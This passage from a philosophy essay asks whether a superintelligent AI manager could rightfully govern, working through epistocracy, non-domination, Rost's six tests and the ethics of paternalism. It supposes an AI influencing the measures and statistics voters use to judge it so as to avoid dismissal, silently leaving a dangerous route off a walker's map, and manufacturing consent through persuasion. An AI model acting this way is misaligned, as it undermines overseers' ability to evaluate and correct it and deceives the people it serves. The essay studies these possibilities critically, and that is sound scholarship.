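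This kind of authority varies from person to person and from issue to issue. The agency may have authority over the farmer's use of fertiliser but not over his quarrel with his brother, or over a chemist downstream who understands the local water better than it does. *Authority and Expertise* develops this into an argument against epistocracy. An expert's orders are worth obeying only if they make up for some weakness in the subject's own judgement. They don't if working out what the expert requires is as hard as working out what to do. In a society with many different outlooks, citizens may have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has general authority over all of them.

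A superintelligence could overcome part of this problem, since it could explain to each person exactly what to do and would know more than all the rival experts. Differences in outlook would be harder to overcome. A pacifist and a general could agree on the harm a war would do and still have reason to follow advisers with different values. If there is a single correct view about war and the machine has found it, perhaps both should follow the machine, but neither can confirm that it has.

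In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that Raz's approach lets people obey an authority they don't understand only if they can judge its record for themselves, by comparing its results with what would have happened otherwise. A superintelligence would change so much at once that this comparison might be nearly impossible. It could also predict which measures people would use to judge it and influence those measures.

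Raz himself made an exception for matters in which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is plausibly one of them. Choosing a country's laws is a less clear case, since no citizen chooses them alone.

### What a people would lose

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), Sean Donahue, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. The word "collectively" rules out the objection that a group of people would decide better. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to this version, which is plausible. Giving extra votes to the well informed, for example, would tend to favour groups that are already better off, but an AI that took away everyone's vote would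 favour none of them.

Donahue uses AI rule to isolate what he thinks is wrong with all epistocracy, and he doesn't conclude that people should accept it. In his view, epistocracy gives peoples, as opposed to individuals, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. A country might argue for a year about refugees from a neighbour's war and then vote to take in 200,000 of them. Under AI rule, the same refugees might get the same houses, perhaps sooner, and individual citizens could still be generous to them, but the country would have no decision of its own to be proud of.

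People do care about this, and the point holds even if the AI is better at everything. But it has to be weighed against what the AI could do. In a country of ten million people where 90,000 die each year, AI rule that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save 9,000 lives a year. Few people, and especially few of those who would die, would think a record of moral achievement worth that many lives every year.

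But the country could also get the benefit by keeping its legislature and taking the AI's advice. If it followed enough of the advice to prevent 8,100 deaths a year, there would be 900 more deaths a year than under AI rule. If it prevented only half as many deaths as AI rule would, the difference would be 4,500. Adelstein's doubt that people act on unwelcome moral advice matters a great deal because the number of extra deaths depends on how much of the advice the country follows.

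Even 900 deaths a year is a lot to accept, and at some point the deaths weaken the objection itself, because a people that knowingly let thousands of its members die to protect its record of moral achievement would badly damage that record. Accepting help, and giving up some power to get it, might be the more admirable decision. The objection gives little reason to keep humans in charge of scheduling ambulances. It looks strongest for choices that express what a society values and don't put many lives at risk, such as whom to admit, how to punish, and how to remember a war.

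The stakes also depend on how badly democracies do. The philosopher Christopher Jay explains that Estlund's case for democracy gives a central place to a list of "primary bads" that includes war, famine, epidemic and genocide. If democracies with good advice mostly avoid these, the losses from keeping human rule may be moderate enough for Donahue's good to matter. But it's hard to see how that good could matter if only the AI could prevent a genocide.

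It is also unclear who enjoys this good. Estlund doubts that a people has interests that count separately from those of its members, even if it can act as a single agent. Donahue's supporters could reply that the achievement is valuable to the citizens who took part in it, but then it would have to be weighed against those citizens' other interests, including their interest in staying alive.

### The kindly master

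The objections so far concern whether the manager would have a right to rule. Republican philosophers, a school unconnected with the American party, ask whether people would be free under such a manager, meaning not subject to anyone's unaccountable power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) sets out Philip Pettit's version of this view, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make.

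The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave comes and goes as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit says the slave is unfree. Someone who constantly flatters a bad-tempered spouse to avoid an outburst is in a similar position, even if the outburst never comes. But interference doesn't always make someone unfree. An alcoholic, for example, may be grateful to a friend who locks up the drink.

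Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a rival view, on which freedom depends on actual or probable interference. This view can explain why a slave is less free than other people even if he is always polite and nobody ever stops him. Suppose he can be polite or rude on Monday, and can go to town or stay at home on Tuesday. If his master would keep him at home after any rudeness, he can't be rude on Monday and then go to town on Tuesday. The flattering spouse has lost options in the same way. The two views disagree only about a master who wouldn't interfere whatever the slave did. Carter and Kramer's side can say that this slave is free but that something else is wrong, such as the insult of being owned.

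A well-meaning superintelligence is close to that perfect master. If it were certain to interfere only to prevent murders, then on the rival view people would be about as free as they are with an excellent police force. For Pettit they would be unfree however well it behaved. But people couldn't be certain of its intentions, and the surest way to make unwanted interference unlikely would be to keep some control over the system. So in practice the rival view also gives people a strong reason to want the control Pettit wants for them, although it would let them give up that control if they ever had good enough grounds for trust.

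If, as Pettit argues, the capacity to interfere makes people unfree, a superintelligence might dominate them even as a mere adviser, because it could outwit them. Legal power would still matter, since a system that commands the police can interfere more easily and with less risk. But the republican objection applies to building the system at least as much as to putting it in charge.

Some philosophers think that automation could make people freer in Pettit's sense. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and aren't affected by hunger or bad moods as officials are. This is plausible for a program that applies a published rule to benefit claims. But a superintelligence that planned a health service would have enormous discretion, and might have a will of its own. Sparks and Jayaram also say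 that when a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the result, because otherwise the algorithm may simply carry out the will of the people who made it.

### Rost's six tests

Rost's framework combines several of these objections. He thinks all theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and he examines what happens when they don't. To give delegation a fair chance, he considers a modest arrangement in which a superintelligence sincerely tries to do a limited job, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep everything else, can suspend or dissolve its role, and must renew it periodically. A general manager of human welfare would have far more power, so wherever the modest version fails, the general one presumably fails too.

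He applies six tests and treats each as necessary. Before turning to the superintelligence, he tries each test on an institution that already exists.

| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement meet a defensible standard of rightful authority? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
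| Accountability | Can people see its reasons, demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The dictators of ancient Rome | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and direct what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
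| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' checks on EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it breaks? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however people built the system. He thinks institutional designers could make progress on two of the four, subsidiarity and resilience. Subsidiarity fails because the system's mandate tends to grow. Legislatures see how well the system does and give it more to do, a crisis tempts everyone to let it exceed its powers, and the boundaries between subjects are vague. Independent courts might enforce its limits. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system, and several systems that checked one another might be safer.

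The other two are harder. For legitimacy, Rost relies on a principle associated with John Rawls, that governments must justify their power with reasons citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways a machine's reasons might be inaccessible. They may be opaque, as with the COMPAS software used in American sentencing, whose maker kept its workings secret. Disclosure or better tools could solve that. Or they may be incomprehensible, so that humans couldn't follow them even with full access, unlike a judge's 200-page opinion, which a determined reader can get through. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways people can't.

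That doesn't follow in every case, because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Few people can work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Some political proposals can be checked in a similar way. If the superintelligence produced a bus timetable that served every village with fewer buses, the council could check it without knowing how the system produced it. Other proposals depend on forecasts that people can't check in advance, such as that a tax cut now will prevent a riot in ten years. Rost's legitimacy problem therefore seems real but narrower than he suggests. He acknowledges that the failure would no longer need new theory if the obstacle turned out to be opacity.

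Superintelligence is a problem for non-domination because the usual remedies wouldn't work. When officials have too much power, reformers can replace them or narrow their mandate. But the danger here comes from the difference in ability, so it remains after any reform that leaves the superintelligence as capable as before. Rost thinks Pettit's theory leaves unclear what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of a ruler that outperforms them at everything, including arguing over those decisions.

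He observes that the checks on a central bank make up for weaknesses in one another. If the bank is obscure about its reasoning, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. But these checks all depend on overseers who can evaluate what the bank is doing. If overseers can't evaluate a superintelligence, its explanations, its answers to their questions and their threats of punishment all lose their value at once.

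An obvious objection is that Rost rigged the result by testing a superhuman ruler against standards that assume human rulers. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests distinguish a central bank from a sentencing algorithm, but not that any superintelligence could pass them. His second reply is better, because he accepts that the tests rest on democratic commitments and asks at each failure whether the arrangement or the theory is at fault. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reject those commitments, but would still need a way to know whether the outcomes were good.

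### Whether the power to dismiss it is enough

A supporter of the manager could reply that Pettit's alcoholic isn't dominated because he can ask for the key back. If people gave the manager a mandate they could revoke at any time, they would be in the alcoholic's position, not the slave's.

Rost thinks a formal power to revoke the manager's mandate means little if people can't judge its performance. Suppose a county gives the manager its health budget for four years, and avoidable deaths fall from 900 a year to 850. Voters are pleased and renew the mandate. Perhaps the same money could have brought deaths down to 700, but the manager may be the only one able to work that out. If deaths had risen to 950 because the population was ageing, voters might have dismissed a manager that had done an excellent job.

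But people can control something without being good at judging it. A family that could dismiss its butler on a whim wouldn't be under his domination, even if it understood little about his work. Similarly, a public that could remove the manager for bad reasons or none would at least not be at the manager's mercy. It might use that power foolishly, but that is a problem of competence, not freedom. Rost seems to confuse the two.

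A revocable mandate removes domination only if voters can form the wish to revoke it independently of the manager. In Asimov's fiction, Susan Calvin thinks that the Machines can allow for disobedience in advance and quietly remove their opponents. A manager that chose which statistics to publish, or simply understood what made voters anxious, could affect whether they wanted to revoke its mandate. Voters would keep the legal power to revoke it, but the manager would, in effect, decide when they used that power.

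Comparison would help with this. If the county next door kept human administrators, voters could compare deaths in the two places without understanding how the manager allotted money. The two counties would have to be similar, and people whom the manager didn't control would have to collect the figures. This could work for hospital budgets, school meals or road repairs, but not for a decision to go to war, which happens once and has nothing similar to compare it with. It also wouldn't reveal losses that nobody had thought to measure. These limits suggest that revocable mandates are safest for repeated decisions with visible results, which excludes many of the decisions people might most want a superintelligence to make.

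### Being popular and being authorised

CNBC reported in May 2021 that more than half of Europeans wanted to replace lawmakers with AI. ChatGPT was released about eighteen months later, so few of them can have had much experience talking to a capable system. A majority like this would be politically important, but it wouldn't give an AI the right to rule.

One reason is that answers depend on the alternatives people have in mind. Someone may prefer a machine to the current members of parliament mainly out of contempt for those members. A pollster who asked "Would AI make better decisions than your politicians?" would probably get a different result from one who asked "Should AI make decisions that you and your neighbours could never reverse?" Only the question about irreversible decisions is about authority, while the one about better decisions is close to Estlund's second claim, that some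 know better.

People who answer a survey don't authorise anything. The players in Koster's experiments came closer to authorising a rule, because their votes decided which one they would play under.

An institution may also have every right to make an unpopular decision, as when a court protects an unpopular minority. On Estlund's account, the right to rule depends on whether people with a wide range of reasonable views, including those who would lose from a particular decision, could accept the basis of the power. A survey in which 55% favoured AI rule wouldn't show whether the other 45% had reasonable grounds for refusing it.

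A referendum would be better evidence of consent, because its voters know they are making a decision. But Estlund mentions an old puzzle about whether democracy is required even if voters would decide against it, and a vote for permanent AI rule would raise that puzzle. Such a vote would bind those who voted no and everybody born afterwards. An ordinary election also binds its losers, but they can try to win the next one.

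## Paternalism, and which objections to it survive a ruler who knows better

Even a manager with undisputed authority would need a reason for each thing it stopped people from doing. Often the reason would be to protect someone else. If it stopped people for their own good without their consent, it would be acting paternalistically. Most objections to paternalism come from writers who had human officials in mind, and officials are often wrong about other people's lives. A superintelligence would presumably be wrong much less often, so imagining one helps show how much of the case against paternalism depends on the ruler making mistakes.

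### Dworkin's three conditions

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a widely used definition. X acts paternalistically towards Y if X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, without Y's consent, and only because X believes that doing so will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds the interference condition the trickiest. Force and lies clearly count, and so does withholding information that someone has a right to. His harder case is a father who thinks one of his children is hopeless with money, and so leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to use it in the child's best interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the child has lost. A manager that controlled most of what people wanted could do a great deal of this, steering them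 by what it offered without taking away anything they were entitled to.

The consent condition covers any action taken without a person's consent, even if it doesn't go against their wishes. It therefore includes secret interference, since a person who doesn't know what is going on neither agrees nor refuses.

The word "only" in the last condition causes trouble, because people usually act for several reasons. A legislature might require seat belts out of concern for drivers even though the cost to hospitals would have been reason enough. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, points out that hundreds of members of a parliament may vote for the same law for different reasons. He argues that paternalism lies in the combination of a particular reason with an interference with a particular person, not in the law itself. The manager could trace effects that people miss, so it could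 nearly always cite some benefit to a third party, but on Grill's view citing that benefit wouldn't remove a paternalistic motive.

### The bridge, the seat belt and the missing path

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, distinguished soft paternalists, who would interfere only with choices that are uninformed or not voluntary, from hard paternalists, who would sometimes override informed, voluntary choices as well. Paternalists can also differ over whether to correct only the means people choose or their ends too. Dworkin gives the example of two people who jump out of windows, one because he believes he will float gently to the ground and the other because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A paternalist who corrects only means would restrain only the first.

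In *On Liberty* (1859), still the starting point for this debate, John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought a bystander may seize the man if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. In Dworkin's version, the bystander can't warn the man because the man speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him until he understood the danger and then let him cross, even if he meant to kill himself, whereas a hard paternalist might still hold him back.

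Soft paternalists allow force mainly where talking is impossible or too slow, as when a man about to cross an unsafe bridge speaks only Japanese. A superintelligence could warn him in Japanese, or tell him about the bridge before he left home. A manager that could inform anybody at any moment would rarely have this excuse for using force, so soft paternalism gives a wiser ruler fewer grounds for interfering than a less knowledgeable one.

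A seat-belt law is less clear-cut. If a driver prefers safety to convenience but doesn't bother to buckle up, the law corrects his choice of means. If he prefers convenience, it overrides one of his ends. A human legislature can't tell these drivers apart, so it writes one rule for both. A manager might be able to tell them apart and compel only those who prefer safety but don't bother. That would better respect what drivers want, but the manager would have to find out what each of them cares about, and some people would rather wear the belt than be scrutinized.

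Nudges change how a choice is presented, without removing an option or making it more expensive. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, suggested enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, and putting healthy food at eye level in school canteens. Dworkin isn't sure that nudges are paternalistic at all, since giving someone information or a good argument also improves their choices, and nobody objects to that. He thinks it matters more whether nudges are manipulative, meaning that they distort the way people reach decisions.

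A human planner's nudge leaves people some real freedom because it works on only some of them. A superintelligent manager might find the wording and timing that would work on each person 99 times in 100. People could still refuse, but hardly anyone would, so in practice the nudge would differ little from a ban.

Suppose a walker asks the manager for winter routes across the hills. The shortest crosses a pass where avalanches kill somebody most years, and the manager silently leaves it off her map. The omission differs from a nudge because it removes the option as far as the walker can tell, and from an ordinary ban because nobody has forbidden her anything. If she had a right to an honest answer, the omission meets all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. Soft paternalists couldn't defend it, since they aim to let her decide once she knows the danger. A paternalist about means could defend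 it if she most wants to get home alive. But if the manager has misjudged what she wants, she will never find out and so won't know to complain. That makes the silent removal worse than openly closing the pass, even if both save the same number of walkers.

### Laws that bind everyone for other reasons

Many collective decisions are not paternalistic. When a council stops a factory from dumping waste in a river, it protects the people downstream, and may do so even if the factory's owner never agrees. The fine in the public goods game has a different justification. Each player wanted the rule because it would bind the others too, and that reason for enforcing it would disappear if the players stopped wanting it.

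Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalism, even though it restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers, because the smokers know the risks and accept them. He calls it impure paternalism because the ban also restricts people it isn't meant to protect.

A law can also be paternalistic towards some people and not others. Grill's examples include speed limits, which protect pedestrians as well as drivers. A pedestrian who never drives might dislike the limit, but it can't be paternalistic towards him because it doesn't stop him doing anything. Product safety rules stop everyone from buying a dangerous chainsaw. Most customers are glad of this, and the rules are paternalistic only towards those who object.

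Dworkin and Feinberg have both suggested letting the majority settle how to classify such measures. On this view, a measure isn't paternalistic if most of the people it restricts consent to it and it is meant to benefit them, though it may be unfair to the rest. Grill doubts that this works. Suppose 1,000 people vote on banning a drug and 700 are in favour. If the 700 want help in resisting the drug themselves, the suggestion is reasonable. But if 600 of them would never touch it and voted for the ban to protect the other 300 from themselves, this looks like paternalism by a majority. Before treating the 700 votes as consent, a manager would have to know why people cast them.

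### Overriding a vote for the voters' own good

Imagine that 500 adults and their children live in the sheep farmer's valley, below an unstable slope. The manager puts the chance of a deadly landslide at 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. The adults understand this and vote by 300 to 200 to stay. May the manager move them anyway?

If the valley were a single person, it would be like the man at the bridge who knows the bridge is unsafe. But Estlund, who doubts that a people has interests apart from those of its members, rejects the comparison. Even if a group did have a right to govern itself, an outvoted member wouldn't be governing himself when the group exercised that right. The 300 are deciding for the 200 and for all the children, so the manager could overrule the 300 to protect other people.

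Estlund is therefore comparing two individual rights, one against interference and one against unequal rule, either of which might give way if people decided badly enough. He calls the reason for stepping in an "improvement rationale", and it covers moral mistakes as well as imprudent ones. His "epistocratic paternalism" is broader than Dworkin's paternalism because it also includes overruling voters for treating someone else unjustly.

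Estlund also notices a difference that defenders of democracy might use. When voters in a democracy pass a seat-belt law, they have to wear the belts too, and each has as much power over the others as the others have over him. So people can accept some paternalistic laws without accepting that anyone should have more power than anyone else. Estlund doesn't say whether this is enough to defeat the case for rule by the wise, but it does seem to count heavily against the manager. He observes that rulers can be unequal to their subjects by having more power over the laws or by being less subject to them. Officials sent from abroad to a colony, for example, might have only one vote each and still have power over the residents that the residents lack over them, if the colony's laws don't apply to the officials. The manager would be unequal in both ways, because it would decide alone and wouldn't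 be subject to its own decisions.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's theory gives the manager more support. On Estlund's reading, Rousseau thought that people are free under laws that match the general will, because the general will is part of each person's own will. Voting is merely the most reliable way to discover it. If an oracle could discover it more reliably, people would be just as free under the oracle's laws. Estlund doesn't endorse this theory, which relies on treating what people would will on reflection as though they had already willed it.

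The valley becomes a plain case of hard paternalism only once the manager has found good homes elsewhere for the 200 and for all the children, and the 300 adults who stay know the odds. The vote then hardly matters, because each of them is risking his or her own life. In many political decisions, though, the losing side can't move away. A country can't go to war for only the citizens who voted for it. A manager that overruled such a vote would be protecting the minority and treating the majority paternalistically in the same act, and it could justify that act much more easily as protection of the minority.

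### What knowing better does to the objections

In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) separates the practical objection that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the objection that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. With some exceptions on both sides, a superintelligence would defeat the practical objection but not the objection based on autonomy.

Mill argued that people know their own interests best. The legal scholar Pope also calls this the argument from "paternalistic distance". A superintelligence could largely remove that distance, since it might know the farmer's heart, debts and moods better than he does. So the argument mostly fails when it comes to choosing the means to his ends.

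It does better with ends, because sometimes there may be nothing further to know. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, represent how well a life goes as a list of ratings, one for each thing the person cares about, and they don't assume that the ratings can be added up. Take a woman who cares about her career and her family and can choose among three lives:

| | Career | Family |
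|---|---|---|
| Surgeon in the city | 8 | 3 |
| Country doctor | 5 | 6 |
| Hospital administrator | 4 | 5 |

The country doctor's life beats the administrator's on both counts, so the manager could usefully tell her to forget about administration. But neither of the two remaining lives beats the other. If her values really don't rank them, neither life is best for her, and the manager has no better answer to put in place of hers. Many philosophers would reply that she does have a way of trading career against family but hasn't worked it out yet. That is probably true of some choices and not of others.

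Mill thought the strongest argument against interference in private life was that the public usually interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place. Dworkin explains how this can support a complete ban on paternalism. Even if interference sometimes helps, a state that can't tell the good cases from the bad may do better never to interfere. This argument wouldn't apply to a manager that could tell them apart. But the people supervising it couldn't, and they might still want a complete ban because it would be the only rule they could check. The argument would then depend on their ignorance rather than the manager's. A well-meaning manager also wouldn't abuse its power, but whoever gained control of the manager might.

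Arguments from consequences have a limit even against human rulers. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin distinguished two of Mill's arguments, one from consequences and one about the value of free choice, and held that the first could establish only a presumption against interference. Good enough evidence overrides a presumption, and a superintelligence would have a lot of evidence.

Mill also thought that people develop judgement and self-control only by using them, as they do muscles. This objection doesn't depend on the ruler being ignorant. A wise manager would know it and would let people make mistakes they could learn from, the way parents let a child fall off a low wall. But this is only a reason to interfere less, because a man who drowns when the bridge collapses can't learn from his mistake. It is harder to say whether people would develop in the same way if they knew the manager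 would always protect them from serious harm. Many people would be happy never to make a decision that could go badly wrong, but they may miss something important as a result.

A related argument is that unusual lives are experiments from which everybody else learns what is worth doing. A superintelligence could predict the results of many of these experiments. If it had a complete and correct account of the good, it would learn nothing from them. If it was at all unsure, it would have a reason to protect eccentrics, since a manager that discouraged every life it thought mistaken would never see the evidence that it was wrong. People would also lose something if the experiments stopped, because a neighbour who is visibly happy living on a boat is more convincing than a forecast. But this argument is a somewhat weak basis for a right, because it protects eccentrics for the sake of what others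 learn from them.

The objection from authority does not depend on who knows more. Mill wrote that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", and followers of Kant say that overruling a competent adult treats her merely as a means to her own good. A superintelligence would therefore need permission, just as a surgeon does.

Most defenders of this authority accept that it covers only people who are competent to make the decision in question. Estlund's point that a ruler's superior ability doesn't make the subject incompetent seems right for familiar decisions, such as whether to smoke or whom to live with. But a superintelligence might create new decisions. Suppose someone has a week to accept or refuse a treatment that would permanently change what she enjoys, with effects that no human could understand. She may be no more competent to decide this than a child is to take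 out a mortgage. It would be reasonable to stop her for a while, though it might be more reasonable not to offer the treatment.

Autonomy can also be a reason for interference. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. A person who signed over every future decision to the manager would be doing something similar. A manager that accepted Mill's argument would have to refuse, which would itself be paternalistic.

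Finally, some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. Seana Shiffrin (2000) describes the paternalist as putting his judgement in place of another person's, on a matter that is properly hers, because he thinks his is better. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong says that the paternalist treats people as unable to run their own lives and so denies their standing as free and equal citizens. An official who takes over a man's bank account can insult him in this way even if the man is bad with money.

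Paternalism would probably be less insulting from a superintelligence. Few people feel belittled when a computer beats them at chess. Much of what hurts about paternalism is being ranked below someone who ought to be an equal, and the manager would rank all humans below itself but need not rank any of them below the others. But Shiffrin also objects that paternalism takes over a decision that belongs to the person. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's low opinion of that person, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to an official. The insult could also come from other people. A person would have reason to resent her fellow citizens if they put the manager in charge because they thought people like her couldn't cope.

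### Conly's defence of coercion

A superintelligence's knowledge therefore does least to answer the objections from authority and insult. Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) attacks them directly. She argues that people value autonomy so highly largely because they assume adults are good at getting what they want, an assumption she says decades of psychological research have contradicted. People care too little about their future selves, expect bad luck to happen to others, and stick with whatever they are already doing. These are mistakes about means. Conly takes people's ends as given and wants the law to stop people from defeating them. If a smoker wants above all to see his grandchildren grow up, a ban on cigarettes helps him do what he wants.

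She argues that a law that allows for these weaknesses insults nobody, because everybody has them, including legislators. People already accept that a chemist won't sell them antibiotics without a prescription, and hardly anyone feels humiliated by it. She also thinks bans are more honest than nudges, because everyone can read a ban, argue about it and vote to repeal it, whereas a nudge exploits the weaknesses that cause the trouble. Those who most need help may also ignore a nudge.

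Paternalism can also be defended on grounds of fairness. Freedom to make bad choices mostly harms people who are imprudent, poorly informed and easily tempted, often because of how they grew up. Someone who defends the freedom to smoke on principle should be prepared to say why a man who wanted to quit for thirty years had to die at 58 for that principle. Leaving him to make his own choice wasn't neutral either, since the tobacco companies were trying to keep him smoking.

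Conly would ban something only if the ban served people's long-term ends, worked, did more good than harm, and was the most efficient way to get the result. Human governments often fail these tests because they share their citizens' biases, listen to lobbyists, and have to write one rule for everybody. Suppose that out of 1,000 smokers, 850 wish they could stop and 150 would go on smoking however much they knew and however long they reflected. A ban helps the 850 but harms the 150. A superintelligence might be able to identify the 150 and license them to smoke. A superintelligence probably strengthens Conly's argument more than anyone else's in this debate, because it removes the usual objection that the people writing the rules are no wiser than the people obeying them.

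Even advocates of nudging would find it hard to object to a ruler who knows better. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein says that nudgers ask coercive paternalists, "Who do you think you are?" Nudgers suspect that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons. But he says that if the evidence is very strong, they might support bans, even to protect people from their own mistakes. A preference for nudges that rests on doubt about the evidence would weaken as a superintelligence supplied more evidence.

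Still, the case doesn't support unlimited interference. Some people want to give up smoking by their own efforts, and a ban defeats that aim even if it improves their health. The licences are also more intrusive than a crude law that applies to everyone alike, because a smoker who is refused a licence learns that the manager has examined his wishes and found that they aren't really his.

The larger difficulty is the number of bans. Human legislatures have time to ban only a few things. A manager could find a thousand habits that work against people's own ends, and a ban on each, considered alone, might pass Conly's tests. Together the bans would leave people with very little to decide, much like the households that Williamson's humanoids took over. Conly can reply that losing control is a harm, and that the thousandth ban does more harm than the first because so little is left to decide.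 That reply seems right, and it means the manager would have to assess its bans together. Her argument then strongly supports open bans on a limited number of things that do serious harm and that few people, on reflection, want, which may well include tobacco.

### What researchers and developers ask of present AI

London and Heidari, of Carnegie Mellon University, have turned some of these ideas into formal criteria for AI systems. They start from the lives open to a person, given her resources, her abilities and the society she lives in. An AI's action is permissible only if it leaves her at least one life above a basic minimum in such things as health, bodily integrity and control over her surroundings. The action must also respect her own plans. For each life open to her that no other available life beats by her considered values, it must leave her that life or one at least as good. To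 count as assistance, the action must also improve her position.

In the doctor's case, an AI could remove the administrator's job without breaking this rule. It couldn't remove the surgeon's life, because the country doctor's life is worse for her career. The rule would also allow the manager to leave the avalanche route off the walker's map, provided that no life she most wanted involved crossing that pass. London and Heidari say that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they have a stricter test for paternalism. They illustrate it with a friend who sees you absent-mindedly board the wrong train and pulls you off before the doors close. Interference with a competent adult is justified when all of the following hold:

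- The one interfering knows what the person would choose if she were well informed and had thought about it.
- She is ignorant of some fact that would change her choice.
- The circumstances leave no way to tell her.
- The burden on her doesn't outweigh the risk of doing nothing.

The doctored map fails the test because the manager could have told the walker about the avalanches. A superintelligence could usually tell people what they need to know, so it would seldom pass. The smoker who knows the risks and wants to quit is a harder case. He isn't ignorant of anything, so a ban can't meet the test, but he also isn't acting on his considered values, which is what London and Heidari most want to protect. Conly's argument is about people like him. London and Heidari's own examples suggest that he should bind himself, like a drinker who installs software while sober to stop himself from sending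 messages when drunk. They think that justified paternalism is rare and that designers should keep it to a minimum, partly because an AI's idea of someone's values will often be wrong. That reason would be weaker for a superintelligence.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. They compare good guidance to the advice of a doctor or lawyer, whose client keeps the final choice. That comparison is less reassuring if the system is very persuasive, because it might be able to obtain whatever consent it needed. They recommend long-term studies of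 whether an AI builds up its users' abilities or makes them dependent, which would detect some of this influence. They leave open when an AI may, for a user's long-term good, resist what he says he wants, and who has the standing to define that good.

According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Sunstein thinks that AI in liberal democracies should help people overcome missing information and bias while preserving their dignity and freedom of choice. To avoid "silent paternalism", he wants governments that write AI specifications to state their aims openly and leave people real choices. The walker's map is a good example of the silent paternalism he worries about.

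The developers' own rules mostly favor giving advice. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out whose instructions its models should follow when the company, a developer and a user disagree. Under these rules, the models should push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, but respect the user's final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of the document where the public disagreed with it. The company rejected some proposals as too risky, including one to allow erotica.

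Anthropic wants its model Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to respect users' decisions about their own lives, and to lean towards their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported that the constitution also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. The constitution urges extreme caution about giving AI systems important powers that could become irrevocable, and says that people should avoid doing so for now where possible.

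These rules concern systems that people can do without. If a chatbot refuses to help plan a dangerous climb, the climber can buy a guidebook, so the refusal hardly interferes with him. If a manager controlled the guidebooks, the ropes and the road to the mountain, the same refusal would amount to a ban. The manager could still say, like the father with his will, that it had only declined to give something. Anthropic's requirement not to disempower humanity plainly forbids an AI to seize control. It is less clear whether the requirement would also forbid an AI to take control permanently if most people asked it to, and Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts suggests that their request wouldn't be enough to justify it.

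## Deciding by what people would want if they knew more

A defender of the manager can reply that it imposes nothing on anyone, because it does only what people would choose for themselves if they knew the facts and had time to think. On this view, if a smoker would ban his own cigarettes on reflection, a manager that bans them is carrying out his will. Soft paternalists use this reasoning in a limited way when they stop a man from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, but the manager's defender would use it to justify laws, budgets and perhaps the manager's own power.

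Isaiah Berlin attacked an older version of the argument in 1958. He allowed that a state might sometimes be right to coerce a man for his own good, including a good the man would recognise if he were better informed. But he rejected the further claim that, because the man's "real" self agrees, he isn't being coerced, and called it a "monstrous impersonation". A manager that admits to coercing the smoker has to weigh what he loses, which it would see no need to do if it believed he had agreed.

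### What each kind of consent permits

A woman going into hospital to have her gallbladder removed gives actual consent by signing a form. Her consent covers only that operation, and she can withdraw it until the anaesthetic takes effect.

When a nurse comes to take blood and the woman rolls up her sleeve without a word, she gives tacit consent. The gesture counts as consent because both of them know what it means and she could easily have kept her arm at her side. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by using its roads. David Hume replied that, by this reasoning, a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Likewise, if the manager ran every clinic in the country, going to see a doctor would not be consent to its rule.

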